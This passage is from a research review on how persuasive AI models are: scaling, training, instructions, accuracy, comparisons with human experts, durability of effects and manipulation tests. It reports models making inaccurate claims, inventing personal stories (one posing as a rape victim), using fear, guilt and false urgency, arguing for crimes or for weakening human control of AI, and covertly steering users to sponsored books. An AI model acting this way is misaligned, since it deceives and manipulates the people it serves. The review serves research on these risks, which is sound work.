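In the simpler method, the researchers fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 percentage points on average, which could be due to chance. A conversation may rank among the most persuasive because the listener was easy to persuade, so imitating it won't necessarily teach a model what works.

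In the other method, a reward model selected each reply from at least 12 candidates. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on recorded conversations.

The researchers applied both methods, separately and together, to a small and a large Llama model. All the effects below are in percentage points.

| Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|
| General chat training only | 5.93 | 7.64 |
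| With imitation | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| With the reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| With both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

With the reward model, the small Llama did about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 8.55 pp in the same experiment. Most of the gain came from the reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o that chose among the Llama's replies. Fine-tuning the Llama itself did little. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that fine-tuning can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But the complete system here was not small, and the researchers did not show that a small reward model would choose as well.

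Hackenburg and colleagues report in their abstract that post-training increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". This figure is the small Llama's rise from 5.93 to 8.97 pp, the largest gain from the method. Averaged over both Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 pp, or about 32%. For developers' own models, it added 0.63 pp, or about 6%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. The reward model also compared only replies written under the same instructions, and they expect a wider choice would help.

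### Instructions and personal information

Each model also received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others named a strategy. The table gives the results for the third experiment, which used only developers' own models. It also shows the average number of checkable factual claims the models made per conversation.

| Instruction | Effect compared with the basic instruction (pp) | Claims per conversation |
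|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Say that other people agree | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Ask about the listener's views before arguing | −3.47 | 2.4 |

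Across all three experiments, asking models for facts and evidence added 2.29 pp, more than the average gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information is a main source of AI's persuasive power, and estimate that each extra claim is associated with another 0.30 pp. The table mostly fits this, but the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, because models that said other people agreed made almost three times as many claims as models with the basic instruction and persuaded slightly less.

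The benefit of asking for facts also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a prompt asking for facts with a plain one in four newer models. The request for facts made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, though within the margin of error, and made GPT-4.1 substantially less persuasive. Some newer models may already use plenty of facts without being asked.

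Personalization had a smaller effect than these instructions. In the first experiment, the researchers told the model how strongly the participant agreed with the position and how the participant had explained that view. Later, the researchers also used details such as age, education and party in fine-tuning and in the reward model. On average, personal information added 0.43 pp to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no method added as much as 1 pp.

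Earlier studies had found no clear benefit from tailoring or interaction. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each user and found that tailored messages did not differ significantly from untailored ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly better than one generic message. The tailoring result is consistent with a gain of 0.43 pp, which only a very large experiment could detect. The interaction result conflicts more with the British experiments, where conversation added about 3 pp.

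These figures measure what a file of personal details adds, which is only part of the value of adapting to a listener. Even without such a file, a model can respond to what a person says during a conversation. The experiments also did not test an assistant that could draw on months of conversations with someone.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

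Among models given identical chat training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training with a reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation training raised accuracy by 4.9 points and barely affected persuasion.

Accuracy fell more among developers' own models. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 points more than the much older GPT-3.5's.

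Comparisons of accuracy between models are safest within one experiment, because a single model's accuracy can change between experiments by as much as the gap between two models in the same experiment. Without the instruction to give facts, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 70% in the second experiment and 82% in the third.

To test whether false claims made the models more persuasive or were a side effect of producing so many claims, the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The rise was small, so this was a weak test of how lying affects persuasion. However, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were also not more persuasive. The models seem to have persuaded people by supplying a lot of apparent evidence, and to have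 made more mistakes as they supplied more of it.

These choices had a large combined effect. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on their combination of model, instruction, training and personalization. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, they moved it by 26.1 pp. They contained about 22 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

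### Reconciling messages and conversations

The overall trend with model size was no weaker in messages than in conversations, although the message study reports a ceiling and the conversation study a steady rise. A tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 percentage points in the message study, while a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points in the conversation study. The comparison is inexact because larger models often train on more text, which makes their compute grow faster than their parameters. In both studies, much of the gain came from the smallest models catching up.

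The studies differ more on how large a model must be to persuade about as well as frontier models. Both included the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. Its single messages were not significantly less persuasive than those of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus. In conversation, it moved opinion by 5.4 percentage points, which was 3 points less than GPT-4o in the same experiment and slightly less than GPT-4o achieved with one written message.

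A plausible explanation is that conversation demands more of a model. To write a 200-word message, a model only has to stay coherent and argue the assigned side. In a conversation averaging seven turns, it also has to answer objections, remember what the person said and keep finding relevant facts. The gains from basic competence could level off in both settings, but at a much smaller model size for messages than for conversation. This would also explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama did much better than the 8-billion one, while the 405-billion one did only a little better than the 70-billion one. This remains a conjecture, because nobody has tested the same models on both tasks with the same participants and issues.

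### Newer tests of size

Few later studies vary size alone. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) did so with four chat versions of Qwen1.5, from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, but had the models try to persuade each other rather than people. Larger persuaders did only marginally better, and sometimes slightly worse. Listeners did not become steadily easier or harder to persuade with size, and the 7-billion-parameter model changed its stated beliefs most.

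Human listeners reacted quite differently to models of the same sizes. In the British experiments, the persuasive effect rose from 1.7 percentage points for the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to 4.9 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Part of the discrepancy could come from post-training, because Alibaba's own training of the chat versions may have helped the small models more. But the discrepancy is also a reason to doubt that a model's reactions can stand in for a person's, and the test with human listeners is better evidence about influence on people.

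*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that architecture and training method matter more than size alone. One of its examples is a 2022 system for requesting donations, built by Mishra and colleagues, which used models of at most 500 million parameters and reached a donation rate of 67%. This shows that a small, specialised system can do a narrow job, but without the rate for a much larger model doing the same job, it is weak evidence about how training compares with size.

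### What each view can claim

The identically trained models are evidence that persuasion comes with general capability. None of them was trained to persuade, yet the larger ones persuaded better, and the interval for the gain is well above zero. The argument is weakest for the largest models, because an even larger model may gain little if basic competence explains most of the trend.

People who stress training and setting have the stronger case about the best models, although the usual comparison overstates it. Hackenburg and colleagues compare the average gain from scale with the largest difference they found in post-training, 3.5 pp between two versions of GPT-4o. That figure includes conversations in which the reward model chose the replies, and without them it is about 3.1 pp. The reward model was the only successful method that aimed at persuasion, and it added just 0.63 pp to developers'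 own models, less than half the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Its advantage there is cost, since collecting conversations is far cheaper than pre-training a model with ten times the compute.

The GPT-4o result also fits either view. If OpenAI was trying to make the model more useful in general, the model became more persuasive as a by-product, even though its size stayed the same. If OpenAI rewarded long, confident, fact-filled answers, the result reflects that training choice more than a general improvement. OpenAI has not published enough about the update to tell which explanation is right.

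The two Llama models come closest to a direct test because they differ greatly in size but received the same persuasion training. Before that training, the larger model led by 1.7 pp. With the reward model, it led by 0.8 pp, a difference that could be due to chance. Targeted training therefore closed much of a gap produced by about fifty times the compute, which favours the second view. But the same GPT-4o reward model chose the replies for both models, which may have hidden some of the smaller one's weaknesses. A fairer test would give each model a reward model of its own size.

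## How the newest models compare with earlier ones and with human experts

Developers' own models differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of size, but two sets of experiments published in 2026 compare the ones that people use. One ranks seven models and compares some of them with a campaign video. The other compares six models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Neither includes GPT-6 Astra or any of the Claude Fable models.

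### A ranking of seven models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the August 2025 experiment, four models each argued for letting illegal immigrants qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In the November 2025 experiment, three of the four models were newer, and each model argued against the participant's existing view on one of the same two questions.

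The researchers mainly measured how much a conversation raised the share of people agreeing with the model's side, compared with a control group. This measure counts only people who change sides, so the results can't be compared with effects on average opinion, such as those from the 2025 British experiments.

On immigration, talking to a model raised the share by 20.3 pp, while a 43-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 pp. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that models outperform standard campaign advertisements. But the comparison covers only one kind of video about one issue, and the conversations could last more than eight minutes. A campaign can also show a short video to many people who would not agree to discuss tuition fees with a chatbot.

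The researchers rank Claude models first and Grok last in both experiments. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement by 18.7 percentage points (standard error 5.1), GPT-5 by 15.6 (2.9), Gemini 3 by 14.7 (4.2) and Grok 4 by 11.8 (3.0). A standard error shows how far an estimate typically strays by chance. These are large mainly because the results varied between issues and sides. Every model faced the same mix of both, so the errors overstate the uncertainty in the ranking. On the minimum wage, where the results varied less, Claude led Grok by 6.0 points (standard error about 2.0).

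Claude's lead over GPT-5 is less secure because it depends on the instructions. In half of the conversations, the models were simply told to persuade, and GPT-5 came first, at 20.4 pp to Claude's 17.4. In the other half, they were told to rely on facts and evidence, and Claude led GPT-5 by 20.3 pp to 11.0.

### Newer models against their predecessors

Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the newer models' greater persuasiveness to general capability, based partly on a comparison with an earlier study by the same group. They reweighted that study's participants to resemble those in the August experiment on the minimum wage, and estimated a persuasive effect of 5.9 percentage points in the earlier study, compared with 13.6 for the models tested in August. Reweighting corrects for differences in who took part, but not for changes in the instructions or the design of the conversation.

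The raw results of the August and November experiments can't be compared directly, because the models argued fixed positions with everyone in August but argued only with people who disagreed in November. Grok 4 was the only model in both experiments, so its results can serve as a baseline. The table shows how many percentage points ahead of Grok 4 each of the other models was, using only the sides that models argued in both experiments. These are rough calculations from the published estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

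| Developer | Older model's lead over Grok 4 | Newer model's lead over Grok 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 3.4 (1.3) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 9.2 (1.9) | +5.8 (2.3) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: −0.4 (1.2) | GPT-5: 3.6 (1.9) | +4.0 (2.3) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.8 (1.2) | Gemini 3: 4.7 (1.9) | +2.9 (2.3) |

All three developers' models gained on Grok 4, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9. Only Anthropic's gain is more than twice its standard error. The three gains are not independent, because an unlucky result for Grok 4 in November would raise all of them. They also depend on which results are included. Averaging over both sides of each issue in November changes them to 3.4, 4.3 and 1.1 points.

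The newer models therefore probably do persuade better than the ones they replaced, but it is much less clear that general capability is the reason. Each developer changed its post-training between its two models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so the comparison with Gemini 3 is uneven. Grok 4 fits poorly with the by-product view, since it was the newest of the four models in August but had the smallest effect when the researchers used the full five-point agreement scale. Changing GPT-5's instructions also made a difference of 9.4 pp, more than any gain between generations.

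Seven models from four developers, split between two experiments, are too few to show how persuasiveness changes with general capability. A better test would plot persuasiveness against general benchmark scores for many models from each developer, with the same participants and instructions.

### AI against skilled persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI was more persuasive than the best human persuaders they could recruit. The paper, published in June and updated in November, covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener discussed one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the pension age. The researchers randomly assigned listeners to a human persuader or an AI and did not tell them which. A control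 group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. The debaters had also held about five practice conversations each.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of an online research panel | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
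| Elite debaters | Competitors from world debating championships | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

AI moved average opinion by about 12.9 percentage points, and the implied figures for humans are roughly 5 points for random laypeople and 8 for elite debaters. AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over laypeople. On the trend from the 2025 experiments, a model would need nearly a thousand times as much compute to gain about 4.6 points, which is AI's lead over the debaters. Listeners were slightly less likely to drop out when they talked to an AI, but AI remained ahead after a standard worst-case correction for this difference.

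The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, despite their experience. They were used to raising money for charities, but here they had to defend positions on issues such as protest and assisted dying, though they received the issues a week in advance.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener's opinion. They could also stop at any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have said instead. The June version of the paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, reports that coaching narrowed the gap but that AI still led by 4.1 percentage points.

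Earlier comparisons were much closer. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely, depending mostly on the model, the topic and whether the AI wrote one message or held a conversation. Part of the apparent progress since then may therefore come from the switch to conversations, which were also more persuasive than single messages in the 2025 experiments.

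The new results are also not far above those of an older model. In the earlier British experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points on average, even though some of the instructions it was given were weak. In 2026, every model that argued about policy was told to give facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best before. Because the issues were different, the comparison could miss a gain of a few points, but it shows no sign of a large increase in persuasiveness in about a year.

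A ranking of the six models doesn't show a clear advance either. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were the strongest persuaders, followed by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. This agrees with Chen, Kalla and Le about Claude. The ranking also puts GPT-4o in the same group as GPT-5.4, a much newer and generally more capable OpenAI model. But without the size of the differences, the order is only weak evidence about how much either company's models have improved.

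A single model's measured persuasiveness can also vary a great deal with the set-up. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. OpenAI had contractors rate the model's written arguments, which ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted its replies on the forum itself, where it changed people's minds often enough to reach the 98th percentile. On some accounts the model invented a personal history, and on one it posed as a victim of rape. The tests used different measures, so these lies can't explain the whole gap, but being free to invent relevant experience gives a model an advantage that most experiments rule out.

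### Asking for money

The fourth experiment asked people to give up money, because changing a rating on a scale requires no sacrifice. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

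In the June version of the paper, the canvassers raised donations by 6.4 pence per listener compared with the control group, and Claude raised them by 17.2 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. In the November version, Claude was more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

Listeners also rated their partner on seven things that might lead someone to donate, such as helping them plan how to give or making them feel they would regret not giving. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although the researchers had told it to use only one. These ratings may partly reflect how much listeners liked the conversation overall, since people who enjoy talking to someone tend to rate them well on everything.

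Linch objects that the canvassers were competing over fractions of a pound, which may not tell us much about ordinary donations. The firm had raised an average of about £36 from each donor, who gave their own money, whereas the listeners gave up part of a bonus they had just received. The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends from stated opinions to a small real choice, but not how much of that advantage would remain if the choice involved more money.

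### Intelligence or volume

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to find out why AI won. An AI can write a long, detailed reply in seconds, while even a very good debater needs time to type, so the researchers made some of the AI persuaders write at the debaters' pace, with messages averaging about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds before each.

The models did not reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers adjusted it every day according to the formula

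new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. Suppose the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the data. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average down to 51. The method matches lengths only on average, so an individual message could still be longer than a debater would write.

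With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. The number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, but they found it more human.

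Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could not distinguish the remaining difference between AI and humans from zero.

If the fall from 37 claims to 12 caused the whole 4.1 pp drop, each doubling of claims would be worth roughly 2.5 pp, because going from 12 to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. At that rate, a model that already makes 37 claims would need to make 74 to gain another 2.5 pp, and people would have to read them all in the same 15 minutes. An advantage based on the number of claims should therefore become harder to extend.

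The experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limits changed the speed, length and content of messages at once. The 89% is a correlation between averages for a small number of groups, which can easily be high when the groups differ in many related ways. The limits may also have handicapped the AI, because the models had to compress an approach that works best at length, whereas debaters who have always typed short messages have learned to make them effective.

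Chen, Kalla and Le's results are harder to reconcile with an explanation based on facts alone. They had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies on a scale from 1 to 5. When they told GPT-5 to use facts, its rating for citing named sources and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8, but its persuasive effect fell by nearly half. The effect fell on both sides of both issues. The same instruction had also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in August. Across all the models, conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than those with fewer.

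Text length doesn't explain that ranking either. GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, compared with 769 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 570 for Gemini 3 and Grok 4. Claude ranked above GPT-5 overall with about 30% fewer words, and Gemini persuaded more people than Grok with about the same number.

One possible explanation is that telling GPT-5 to use facts made it give up more useful strategies. With the plain instruction, it often asked about the listener's situation and proposed compromises. When told to use facts, it asked fewer questions, showed less warmth, hedged more and made fewer suggestions for action, such as contacting a representative. Of all ten strategies, suggesting action had the strongest association with persuasion. However, a model may suggest action mainly when the listener already seems convinced, so persuasion could be leading to the suggestions instead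 of resulting from them.

The two studies also measured information differently. Hackenburg and colleagues counted every checkable factual claim, while Chen, Kalla and Le rated how prominently a model used named evidence and figures. GPT-5 may have made many relevant factual claims under the plain instruction without citing sources. If so, the instruction changed the style of its evidence more than the amount, and the results do not conflict. Counting the claims in Chen, Kalla and Le's transcripts would test this.

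Volume depends partly on intelligence, because a persuader needs knowledge and judgement to find 37 claims that bear on a stranger's objections. When limited to human speed, AI tied with the coached debaters, so it argued about as well as some of the best debaters in the world. But its winning margin without that limit seems to come mostly from writing faster, an advantage that GPT-4o already had. AI's victory over human experts therefore mainly shows how much speed helps a competent arguer, and is weak evidence that persuasiveness will keep rising as models become more intelligent.

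Part of that advantage also came from the rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone, to stop people from using text written by AI, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Outside the experiment, a professional who argues by text message could prepare answers to common objections and paste them in. Speaking might help people more, because most people talk several times faster than the debaters' pace, which works out to about 33 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. If speed explains AI's lead, the lead should shrink in a spoken conversation, where an AI cannot usefully talk much faster than a person.

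In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The AI Security Institute suggests that the 2025 models may have become less accurate when pushed for more facts because they ran out of reliable ones.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their listeners the same questions again, typically about ten months after a conversation with a debater or layperson and about five months after one with a canvasser. AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. If they faded at the same rate, AI's lead over the canvassers would have shrunk from 5.9 pp to less than 1 pp.

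In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If opinions had kept losing 60% of the remaining effect every month, only about 1% would have been left after five months:

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01.

The persuasive effect therefore seems to fade more slowly over time, with a small part lasting much longer. But this inference comes from comparing different people and issues, and the researchers had not planned the 2026 follow-up in advance. People who answer a survey months later may also differ from those who don't.

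The increase in donations after a single conversation faded even more. The researchers gave people from the fourth experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, and found no detectable difference in how much these people gave to Save the Children.

Changes to other beliefs may last longer. Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, a reduction that lasted at least two months. This may be because someone who learns why a particular conspiracy theory is false may not hear a new argument for it for a long time, while someone who changes their mind about immigration or the pension age will soon hear the other side again in the news. That explanation would fit the campaign experiments, where early persuasion also faded before election day, but no study has compared the two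 kinds of belief directly.

These follow-ups also don't show what repeated conversations would do. Most people who use an assistant talk to it many times, and each conversation could renew an effect before it faded. Or people could tire of the same arguments and start to discount them.

### Who was listening

Both sets of experiments recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hackenburg and colleagues' study paid listeners about £12 an hour, and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Listeners could leave after two exchanges. As in the 2025 experiments, persuaders did not have to win the listeners' attention first, which is normally part of a canvasser's job.

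This is one reason Linch, Tadepalli and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, all doubt that the results carry over easily to real-world influence. Linch estimates that AI's persuasive ability is somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. That estimate covers far more than these experiments do, including building relationships, holding a large audience's attention and changing what people want.

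The human experts were also strangers to their listeners and could not use their voice or reputation. People may be persuaded by a doctor, a friend or a local councillor largely because they already trust that person, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage may not extend to such cases. Face-to-face contact may help less than expected, since the studies they cite found that political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text. They also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive, so telling listeners that the persuader is an AI may not help them much.

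## How models are tested for manipulation

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell the model to change people's minds, so the results don't show whether the model would try without being asked, or whether it would manipulate people to succeed.

A model that is better at manipulation can still manipulate fewer people if it tries less often. Suppose one model changes someone's mind in 20% of its attempts but tries in only one conversation in 10,000, while another succeeds in 5% of attempts but tries in one conversation in 100. Over a million conversations, the first model changes 20 minds and the second changes 500, yet a test that measured only success rate would rank the first as more dangerous.

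### Google DeepMind's experiments

In a study Google DeepMind published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. They tested only Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five turns or read information cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, they rated their view again and decided whether to act on it.

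The experiments covered three settings. In the policy setting, participants considered a national issue, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance setting, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health setting, they compared two supplements, one more effective and the other less risky, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

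The model had a hidden goal in both conditions. In one, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. The percentages below come from the study's published counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Setting | Outcome | Cards | Model with hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
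|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model influenced beliefs most in finance and least in health. Part of that difference comes from the control groups, because the health cards were more persuasive than the others. The researchers had presented the health cards as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the model less helpful and more repetitive in the health setting, possibly because its safeguards made it stick closely to its instructions.

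Actions changed less than beliefs. The increases in policy donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. More people signed petitions after talking to the model, but each petition matched the participant's final view, so some of that increase follows directly from the change in belief.

To measure how often Gemini tried to manipulate people, the researchers had another language model check each reply for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on another group, attempts to make someone doubt the people and institutions around them, attempts to make someone doubt their own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The second model found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal.

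More than three times as many replies contained cues in one policy group as in the other, but the groups did not differ significantly on any outcome. This is good evidence that counting cues is a poor way to predict influence on policy views. It is less clear whether this holds in other settings, because the researchers counted cues in real conversations only for policy. In health, people switched sides significantly more often when the model had instructions to manipulate. The instructions may have worked for a reason other than the cues, since participants in that group also rated the model as more knowledgeable and helpful.

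People were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the model appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked another group or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

The cue counts are also uncertain. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Even experts agreed with it only slightly more than chance. The same model judged both conditions, so the difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either figure.

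Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, people in India were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, but fewer of them strengthened their existing views. The researchers combined all the conditions before comparing countries, so the differences may reflect how people in each country respond to such studies in general rather than how strongly the model influences them.

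### Willingness to persuade on request

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models try to persuade users, not whether they succeed. In its Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, a model is told to convince a user of one of 600 claims. These range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, arguments for weakening human control of AI, and encouragement to commit violent crimes. A second model plays a user who starts out disagreeing, and a third judges whether the first model's latest message is an attempt to persuade.

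Researchers can use simulated users to test topics such as terrorist recruitment, where an experiment on real people would be unethical. Simulated users may not react as real people would, but this matters less when researchers measure what the model attempts. A failed attempt still counts, because the same message might work on someone more vulnerable.

In an earlier test, many leading models that refused direct requests for help with a crime agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on almost all of them, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

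Willingness therefore did not rise or fall consistently as models became more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced it to nearly zero on these topics, which shows that a developer can do so in a leading model. This supports the view that training choices affect willingness more than scale does.

The Gemini result also depends on reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90% of the harmful topics with low effort, but only about 25% with high effort, below the older model's 35%. Reasoning effort made no such difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Less insistent instructions also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate, though only to 75%.

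### Persuading without a request

A model that follows a harmful instruction may never try to persuade anyone on its own initiative. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Persuasion* by removing the instruction to persuade from the same evaluation. They tried to change the behaviour of one Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters in two ways.

In one method, the researchers steered the model's internal activity. They used three directions associated with being evil, flattering users and making things up, and a fourth derived from examples of persuasion. None reliably increased attempts to persuade, even though the first three visibly changed the model's personality.

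The other, fine-tuning, had a much larger effect. The researchers trained one copy of the model on harmless persuasive arguments from a collection published by Anthropic, after removing the deceptive ones. They trained another on replies written to sound evil. The table shows how often each version tried to persuade the user of a claim.

| Type of claim | Original model | Harmless persuasion training | Training on evil replies |
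|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

A company could therefore train a model to argue honestly for harmless positions and find that it also argues for conspiracy theories. The evidence that this spreads to plainly harmful acts is much weaker, because 4% is only about four of 100 claims and the study tested one small model.

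Attempts to persuade are also not always manipulative. The original model tried to persuade users of 91% of the harmless facts, presumably to correct people who doubted them. After harmless persuasion training, the model often took a definite side where it had previously given a balanced answer. This change doesn't show that the model had learned to deceive or exploit anyone.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* found that training a model on arguments from the same Anthropic collection also made its messages more effective. This kind of training can thus increase both willingness and success, although the two studies used different models.

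### What models do for a seller

Companies have an obvious reason to give models persuasive goals. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

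Participants who noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
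| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

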